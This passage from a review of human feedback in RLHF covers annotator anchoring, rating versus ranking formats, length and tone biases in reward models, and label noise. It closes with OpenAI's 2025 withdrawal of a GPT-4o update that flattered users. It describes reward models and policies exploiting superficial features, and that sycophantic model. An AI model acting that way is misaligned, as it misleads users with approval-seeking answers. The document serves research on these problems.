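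Adding more workers did not remove the bias, because everyone saw a batch in the same order. Even with 15 workers scoring each translation, translations that followed a poor one scored on average 0.12 standard deviations lower than translations that followed a good one. Mathur and colleagues expected this to have little effect on rankings of whole translation systems, because each system's outputs appear in random positions. But the scores of individual translations stay biased, and a reward model learns from those scores.

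The influence can run in the opposite direction. On two yes-or-no tasks, Mathur and colleagues found that workers tended to avoid repeating their previous answer. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Applying the same correction to all tasks would therefore make the answers on some of them less accurate.

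High agreement between raters doesn't rule out anchoring either. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people who saw an anchor value before rating chatbot replies gave scores closer to that value and were generally more consistent than people who saw none. Keeping only the most consistent raters, as in the translation study, could therefore favour people who share an anchor.

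Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a different random order. Anchoring then affects different items for different workers, so it averages out like other noise. Random ordering should also work for drift, since each item would come early for some workers and late for others. It is harder to use when people rate a robot that is still learning, because the robot's better attempts come later for everyone. Kharyal and colleagues expected people's standards to shift here, so they designed R4 to let levels merge or new ones appear during training. They tested that feature only with simulated raters.

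## Chatbot answers that were both rated and ranked

People can agree with each other equally well in two feedback formats and still favour different answers in each. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this by collecting both ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers. The two formats gave different results for about 60% of pairs of answers, but most of the disagreement involved ties, and ordinary differences between people may explain much of the rest.

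### Five hundred pairs of answers

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 500 pairs of answers. Thirteen workers scored the 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". Both groups had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgment.

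Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the responses of three of them. They then turned the scores into preferences, counting the answer with the higher score as the winner and equal scores as a tie. They also had GPT-3.5 judge 42,000 pairs in both formats. The table shows their results, regrouped.

| Result for a pair of answers | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
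| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and rankings therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its tables show the correct order.

For people, 45.0 of the 59.4 points are cases where one group called a tie and the other picked a winner, which is a much milder conflict than picking opposite winners. Both groups picked a winner for 41.5% of pairs. They picked opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, or about 34% of the pairs where both picked a winner. If both groups had picked winners by tossing a coin, they would have disagreed on 50% of those pairs.

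One group of people rated the answers and another compared them, so a reversal could come from the change of people or the change of format. To measure ordinary disagreement between people, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie, which put agreement at 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0/2), so changing the format as well as the people made no visible difference to agreement.

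These workers didn't agree much with each other. Random answers with the same mix of ties and winners would have scored about 56% under this rule. The two percentages are also not fully comparable, because the 63.1% compares three combined opinions with three others, which should cancel some of the noise. The 63.1% could still mask a modest effect of format.

Other annotators also disagree about answers that are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, recruited 20 graduate students and had different students compare the same pair of answers in opposite orders. Their verdicts differed for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when all the answers came from one model, as Bansal's did.

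A single person isn't fully consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two answers shown side by side, on the same scale from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by scores given one at a time for 58% of 500 pairs. Since both sets of responses were scores, switching from scores to clicks can't explain this disagreement. Either seeing the other answer changed how people scored, just as seeing a second dictionary changed what students would pay for one with a torn cover, or the scores were unreliable.

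Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, where the same 15 art experts scored 150 Chinese paintings and compared them in pairs. The experts agreed more closely on the order of the paintings when it was based on their comparisons rather than their scores (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement). The advantage remained after the researchers equalised the number of judgments in each format. If chatbot answers work the same way, some of the 60% disagreement is noise in the ratings. But judging paintings doesn't require checking for factual errors, so the result may not carry over.

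### Dense answers

Bansal and colleagues argue that people look for different qualities in each format, but their paper contradicts itself about what those qualities are. According to the abstract, people favoured denser answers when rating them and accurate answers when comparing them. In the body, people who compared answers preferred the dense one, and those who rated answers penalised it.

The example in the paper fits the second version better. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling, using the names PersonX and PersonY once each. Alpaca's first attempt was short but had no blank. The second, a long story about two people and an orange, also had no blank and gave away the answer at the end. Two of the three people who compared the attempts preferred the story, and one of them called the short one "kind of boring". Raters gave the short attempt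 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the story broke the rules.

None of their explanations mentions density. The raters may have checked each attempt against the instructions, while the people who saw two failures side by side chose the one they enjoyed more. In the wider data, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length. Length is only a rough guide to density, but these figures don't support either version of the claim.

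### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Bansal and colleagues next tested whether the format affects what a reward model learns. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Alpaca then generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer with the highest predicted reward, a method called best-of-n (here n = 64).

People again used both formats to judge the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A tie counted as half a win. When people compared answers, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

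| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The reward model trained on comparisons produced about twice as much improvement as the one trained on ratings when answers were judged by comparisons, but it had no advantage when they were judged by ratings. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the reward model trained on the same format, but the human results support this only for comparisons. The 0.7-point lead for ratings in the right-hand column is much smaller than the sampling error, which is about two points for each win rate.

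Ties could explain part of the change. People tie answers more often when they rate them than when they rank them, and counting each tie as half a win pulls every win rate towards 50%. But ties are unlikely to explain all of it, because the gain for the model trained on ratings barely shrank, from 5.3 to 5.0.

GPT-3.5 supplied all the training labels for both reward models, because there were too few human judgments to train on. The experiment therefore can't show whether reward models learn human errors from either format. It does show that people's judgment of two systems can depend on whether they are asked to rate or rank the answers.

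The two reward models also used different losses, squared error for ratings and the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers converted the ratings to preferences and trained a smaller reward model on each set with the same loss. When GPT-3.5 compared the selected answers with DaVinci-003's, the win rate was 47.3% for training on comparisons and 45% for training on converted ratings. When GPT-3.5 rated the answers instead, the win rates were 42% for comparisons and 46% for converted ratings.

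The pattern held, but GPT-3.5 now both supplied the labels and judged the results. If GPT-3.5 has a bias that appears only when it rates answers, the reward model trained on its ratings will learn that bias, and GPT-3.5 will then give higher ratings to answers that reflect it.

The effect was small when the policy was trained further. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Alpaca, each on the answers selected by a different reward model, and had GPT-3.5 judge the results. The copy trained with comparisons led by 1.3 points when GPT-3.5 compared answers, and the copy trained with ratings led by 1.0 point when GPT-3.5 rated them.

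### How comparisons can magnify small differences

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether an appealing but irrelevant feature misleads a judge more easily in one format than in the other. The judges were four language models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers first recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes, and asked the judge again.

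The rewriting reversed about 35% of the verdicts from comparisons and 9% of those from scores. All three features had almost the same effect. The researchers compared the new verdicts with the original ones and not with verdicts on a neutral rewrite, so some of the reversals may come from the rewording itself rather than from the features.

In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction in the prompt, and the researchers told the judges to consider only those instructions. The correct verdict was therefore a tie. When scoring answers from 1 to 7, the judges gave both the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of pairs. When comparing the answers, they called a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs, although the researchers had offered that option.

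The same thing could happen with a person. Suppose an annotator would rate one answer 5.2 and another 5.4 if the scale allowed decimals, only because the second sounds more confident. On a whole-number scale, both get a 5. In a comparison, the annotator picks the second answer, and that choice doesn't record how small the difference was.

A reward model can widen the difference further. If 19 out of 20 annotators choose an answer for its confident tone, the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers under the Bradley–Terry model is $\ln 19$, or about 2.9 units. The gap would be the same if 19 out of 20 had chosen it because they noticed a dangerous mistake in the other answer. A reward model trained on ratings with squared error would add at most a fraction of a point for the confident tone, but could subtract several for the dangerous mistake.

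Language-model judges of speech have a similar weakness. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) added a second of silence to each end of a recording. One judge's scores hardly changed, but in comparisons it chose the padded recording only about 7% of the time.

When two answers have similar ratings, the choice between them can also be random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of answers out of ten, and the average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively. When asked to compare the answers, the models still picked a winner, but they often picked a different one when asked again.

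Scores resist irrelevant features partly because they are coarse, but this also hides real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs in which one answer was better by the researchers' reference standard but an LLM judge had given both the same score. When the judge compared the answers directly, it picked a winner for 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

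Comparing answers therefore makes a judge more sensitive to every difference between them, whether or not it is relevant. Whether this helps depends on how the answers differ. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) found that comparing generally worked better than scoring, but scoring worked better on pairs designed to mislead the judge. Training can also make answers more misleading, as it did in Wen's experiments.

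Feng and colleagues attribute much of the conflict between the formats to scoring. They tested 13 language models as judges and measured how often the answer with the higher score also won the comparison. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the two formats agreed on 46% to 78% of pairs, depending on the judge. When all the answers came from one model, they agreed on only 20% to 42%. GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement in both cases.

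Feng and colleagues suggest that a model scoring a single answer lacks a stable standard for each score, while a second answer gives it something to compare against. However, their measure puts scoring at a disadvantage, because two answers with equal scores can't match a comparison that has a winner. Ties therefore probably explain part of the drop, as they do in Bansal's results.

All these judges were language models. Bansal's human annotators also tied answers more often when rating (40.8% of pairs) than when comparing (30.9%), but the gap was much smaller than for Tripathi's judges. The 35% and 9% therefore can't serve as estimates of how easily people are misled.

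### Both formats from the same annotators

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and rankings from the same people, then trained reward models on each. For each prompt, three to five annotators first scored two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie.

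Annotators' preferences between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the answers' helpfulness scores. However, the annotators saw both answers while rating them and made their choice straight afterwards, so they could easily choose whichever answer they had just scored higher. The correlation is therefore not strong evidence that people reach the same verdict whether they rate or rank answers.

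The researchers had also removed outlying preferences and dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. This filtering raised the annotators' agreement on preferences, corrected for chance, from a moderate 0.489 to 0.843.

When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of the ties in Bansal's ratings may also have occurred because the scale was too coarse to record a preference. An annotator who scored honestly on that scale made no mistake, even though the preference was lost.

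Annotators favored the second answer in both formats, which may reflect a bias. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They gave the second answer the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. The second answers may have been better if stronger models wrote more of them. But if their position on the screen made them look better, the bias affected ratings as well as rankings.

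For the reward models, Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than Alpaca. They used the usual loss for each format, and also tried a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that included the strength of each preference:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A strong preference therefore has three times the weight of a slight one, which reduces the problem of narrow wins counting as much as large ones. The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Each model's score is how often it gave the better answer the higher reward, averaged over four categories.

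| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

Once the loss accounted for preference strength, comparisons did about as well as ratings; the 0.3-point gap between them is too small to mean much on a test of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the responses. Further adjusting the combined model raised its score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

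The result also weakens the idea that a test always favours models trained on the format it uses. RewardBench consists of comparisons, yet the model trained on ratings did as well as the best model trained on comparisons alone. Bansal found a large advantage for comparisons under similar conditions, but used a much smaller reward model, labels from GPT-3.5 and ratings of answers shown one at a time.

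Developers can't necessarily get the same benefit by converting one format to the other. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues turned ratings into preferences by subtracting one score from the other, and found that the resulting reward models were worse than those trained on real comparisons. One possible reason is that their annotators had preferences between equally rated answers, which are lost when equal scores are subtracted.

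### Scores without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the human responses used for RLHF often don't reflect a settled preference. Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were.

Two scores that the same person gave to nearly identical items counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of items (19.9%) had inconsistent scores. In PluriHarms, where the prompts were less alike, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) did.

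One annotator scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In it, a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot replied with a greeting and an offer to help. Another annotator scored two requests for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one 100 for harmfulness and the other 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 PRISM cases in which someone judged exactly the same item inconsistently and sorted them by likely cause. They classed 25 (57%) as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers given by people who have no real opinion. In another 14, people seemed to have formed their preferences while answering. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like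 confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

The 57% is a share of inconsistent cases, not of all annotations. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment about whether an item contains anything people could have a preference about. They report that all the inconsistencies on generic content such as greetings were non-attitudes, but this follows almost directly from how they defined the category.

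Inattention could explain some of the same cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies also occurred among people who passed attention checks, and were more common with certain wording and content. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, probably reflect stable preferences. Both their datasets use scores, so their figures don't show how often people lack a settled preference when they compare answers.

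Their strongest evidence that the inconsistency is more than noise is that less consistent people in PluriHarms gave lower harm scores on average (r = −.65), which is why removing them changed so many majority verdicts. The scale may have created part of this link. Someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so people with high averages will tend to look consistent whether or not they have thought more carefully.

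If so, removing inconsistent annotators would favour those who see harm in everything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model. They suggest that developers show each annotator a few items twice, which costs little and would reveal how often people contradict themselves.

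## Longer answers and rewards learned from comparisons

In several datasets of comparisons, the longer answer wins slightly more than half the time. Training can greatly amplify this preference, and language models trained on those choices can end up writing answers twice as long as before. The preference isn't universal; Bansal's annotators showed no sign of it.

### From a small lean to a strong habit

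Suppose two answers are equally good and annotators choose the longer one 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is

$$\hat r_{\text{long}} - \hat r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23$$

This gap is small, but reinforcement learning can enlarge it. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, with weight $\lambda$, the best policy is

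$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x, y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

If the starting model writes the two answers equally often, the trained policy's odds of writing the longer one are $\exp(0.23/\lambda)$ to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy writes the longer answer exactly as often as annotators chose it. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the odds are about 300 to 1, and the longer answer appears 99.7% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the reward depends on more than length, but a small $\lambda$ can still make the policy write the longer answer almost every time when annotators preferred it only slightly.

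The 55.7% and the 0.04 come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which traced the role of length from the labels to the trained model on three public datasets. Only WebGPT, which covers long answers to general questions, has labels from annotators who compared answers. Stack's labels come from votes on a technical forum, and for RLCD a language model wrote one answer to be good and the other to be bad.

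| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, about 2% of the overall rise. That share is uncertain because few answers from the two stages had similar lengths. When the researchers tripled $\lambda$, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15.1%.

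A correlation of 0.72 between reward and length is compatible with the annotators' mild preference for longer answers. Correlation measures how closely reward and length move together, not how much reward each extra word earns, so it can be high when a reward model has learned little else. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the WebGPT annotators 55.7% of the time, and the reward model matched them only 61.5% of the time. During training, its predictions for most pairs stayed close to even. When it strongly favoured one answer, it usually favoured the longer one, even when the annotators had chosen the shorter one.

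Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. They preferred the longest of eight answers from the starting model only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer, so they weren't simply favoring length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the model added length by writing more descriptively. The experiments used a small model from 2023, and no human judged the results.

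### Confident answers with factual errors

An annotator can see that one answer is longer, but may not realise that a confident tone has made them less critical. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The crowdworkers could consult Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a smaller set of answers themselves.

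| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers. Those answers had the fewest errors, partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to about two answers. They also knew what they hoped to find. Neither problem is likely to explain why crowdworkers reported errors in authoritative answers at less than a tenth of the rate the researchers found.

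Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and with length until answers became repetitive. The correlation with assertiveness may partly reflect good answers coming across as confident. Annotators saw two answers at a time but rated each from 1 to 5, so the study isn't a direct test of comparisons. It does suggest that showing people a second answer doesn't make them check the facts.

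### Changing one feature at a time

Longer answers often contain more information, so choosing them may not be a mistake. To separate length from information, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to exaggerate a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. For length, it padded a concise answer with redundant phrases. The plain version in each pair had also been rewritten, so both carried the same traces of rewriting. Three people compared each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote determined which answer was preferred.

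The four reward models and three AI judges in the study mostly preferred the exaggerated versions. They favoured the padded answer 60.1% of the time and the list 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Lists were the main exception to this difference, because people liked them too.

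Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, that answer had won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time, a preference about as small as the one for length in WebGPT. Yet the reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs, probably because technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise. Annotators who choose the expert answer aren't making a mistake, but a reward model may learn to favor the terms themselves. When the rewriting added jargon without the expertise, people no longer preferred the answer with jargon, but the reward models still scored it higher.

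People's dislike of the padded answers doesn't contradict the lean toward longer answers in WebGPT, because the padded answers are artificial. People may well prefer longer answers when the extra words are useful, but a reward model that can't distinguish useful detail from padding will reward both.

### Preferences that remain at equal length

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find features that might affect which answer people prefer, whereas researchers usually test features they already suspect. For each of seven datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the difference between two answers using a few of 32 learned features. A language model put each feature into words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.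 They left out questions with objectively correct answers.

On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold type raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs rather than bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Removing the effect of length therefore still leaves a strong preference for a particular layout.

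The preference for confidence depended more on the setting. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between an assistant's answers, an answer lost 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer gained 8 points. But in PRISM, where many conversations concerned topics such as abortion and religion, an answer lost 8 points for asserting a definitive opinion. Developers who combine such datasets may be training the reward model on contradictory preferences about tone.

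A reward model trained on Community Alignment could also learn to penalise answers that emphasise environmental sustainability, even when the subject is relevant. Such answers lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the subject was usually irrelevant to the question, so the annotators had good reason to mark it down.

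These are correlations, and an unmeasured quality could explain some of them. The features also miss part of what drives people's choices. On average, predictions based on them improved on chance by 67% as much as an ordinary reward model's predictions did.

### Familiar text

People tend to like text that is easy to process, and predictable text is easier. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this makes trained models repetitive. They write the learned reward as the answer's true value plus a bonus for familiarity, which they measure by how probable the answer is under the model before training on preferences:

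$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + a \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + a/\lambda}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose a model generates one of two equally funny jokes about coffee, and generates the first 60% of the time. With $a = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the exponent is 5. The odds of the first joke rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the model now generates it 88% of the time. The bonus acts as a tiebreaker, so it matters most when many answers are equally good, as in creative writing. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would also reproduce the bonus more accurately.

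To test whether annotators give such a bonus, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores. Answers with more predictable wording tended to get higher helpfulness scores. The estimated weight $a$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two language models they used to measure predictability (p < 10⁻¹⁴ for both).

These scores were ratings, so this test doesn't establish that the same thing happens in comparisons. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or relevance, and a clear answer may be more predictable because it is well written. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so the formula taken literally would favour short answers.

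*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate examples can bring the variety of its outputs closer to the target, by increasing or reducing it depending on the model and the data. But the paper also notes that training on preferences has tended to reduce variety.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no retraining. The user asks for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before preference training, so much of that variety had survived the training. The prompt reduces the effect of the familiarity bonus when the model answers, but the bonus remains in the reward model.

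### Reward models trained on swapped labels

A reward model can also come to favour longer answers when its labels don't. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. At 50%, the labels are no more informative than coin flips. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and repeated each run three or five times.

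The correlation between reward and length was 0.16 with clean labels, and Wu reports 0.39 with half the labels swapped. The increase is less certain than it looks because the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the share of swapped labels went from 0% to 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores had bunched together near zero.

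Even so, a rank correlation of 0.39 after training on random labels can't reflect what annotators preferred. Wu doesn't establish what caused it. The network's internal representation of a text may already vary with the text's length, so that small random adjustments produce scores that do too. The rise between 0% and 30% may have another cause. Random swaps weaken every pattern in the labels, and a reward model can still detect an obvious one like length when it can no longer detect subtler ones.

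Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, which is how often they agree with held-out human choices. Swapping labels reduced accuracy only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers was far more sensitive, halving when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

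When annotators make random errors, such as one in ten clicking the wrong answer, the gap between the two answers' learned rewards narrows but their order stays the same. Accuracy depends only on that order, so these errors don't lower it.

#### Errors on close calls

Wu also compared two versions of the data, one with swapped labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps and the other with swapped labels on the 30% with the smallest. Swapping labels on the clear pairs changed the smaller model's preference on 23% of test pairs. Swapping them on the close ones changed it on 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%).

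This happens even though a wrong label on a clear pair pushes harder against the model's prediction. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close calls. If the model already gives the right answer a 95% chance of winning, a correct label can push by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 55%, the push is 0.45, or nine times as much. There is probably a second reason. The difference that decides a clear pair, such as a rude answer against a polite one, also appears in many other pairs, and their correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. A close call may depend on a difference that appears in few other pairs. Wu's experiment doesn't isolate either mechanism.

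People make more mistakes on close calls too, as did the participants who repeated their comparisons after three days. But those mistakes are milder than the ones Wu introduced by reversing every label in the group, because an annotator who can't tell two answers apart will still be right about half the time.

#### Choosing with a damaged reward model

Wu used best-of-n selection to test whether the damage would reach a model's outputs. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The reward model trained on clean labels then scored the selected answers. When that same model had selected them, the score rose by 0.335. When the selecting model had been trained with half the labels swapped, its choices scored no better than answers picked at random.

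The damaged reward models still gave their selected answers higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew, because the maximum of 64 scores is usually higher than the maximum of 8, whatever the scores measure. A developer who looked only at those scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

The clean reward model scored the answers it had selected, and it had a slight bias towards longer answers. No person read the selected answers, and Wu didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that label errors can make selection useless, but weaker evidence about how much worse users would find the answers.

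### Corrections for length

Singhal and colleagues tried to correct the length bias by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. They also added pairs that labeled a rejected answer to the right question as better than a good answer to a different question, which trains the reward model to take relevance into account. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by its correlation with length.

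| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, although the labels no longer favoured longer answers, which is another sign that the preference can come from the learner. Balancing worked best on Stack, where the policy trained on balanced data produced answers averaging 148 tokens, fewer than before training. AI judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

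Adding mismatched answers did not reduce accuracy. On WebGPT, it shortened the average answer after training from 230 tokens to 139, and the judges liked the results about as much. On Stack, the answers stayed the same length, and on RLCD they got longer and worse.

Correcting the reinforcement learning stage was less successful. Tripling $\lambda$ kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but they won only 45% of comparisons with answers from ordinary RLHF. In the two-answer example, tripling $\lambda$ reduces the odds from 300 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so the longer answer still appears 87% of the time. The larger penalty also limits every other improvement. Directly subtracting reward for length made training fail on two of the three datasets. The AI judges may have favoured longer answers, and if so, the win rates understate how good the shorter ones were.

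Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to train reward models to distinguish substance from padding by adding pairs in which a good answer beat a worse one with a single feature exaggerated. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' preference for lists had already been about as strong as people's and the new examples overcorrected it. Performance on RewardBench hardly changed. Researchers need to measure what people want before making a correction like this, since people may value a feature that looks superficial.

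LMArena users often voted for an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest cases and trained a new reward model. It scored 46.2% on safety questions, compared with 8.9% for the original model and 25% for guessing, with no measurable loss in other abilities. The researchers were willing to overrule users on harmful requests, but overruling someone who chose a longer answer is harder to justify without reading both answers, because the extra words may have been useful.

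## Thumbs-up clicks and the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered people. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by praising poor work or agreeing with a false claim. Among other changes, the update had introduced a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks are two-point ratings, but they come from users rather than paid annotators.

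### What OpenAI changed and why it launched

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added the clicks as another signal and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

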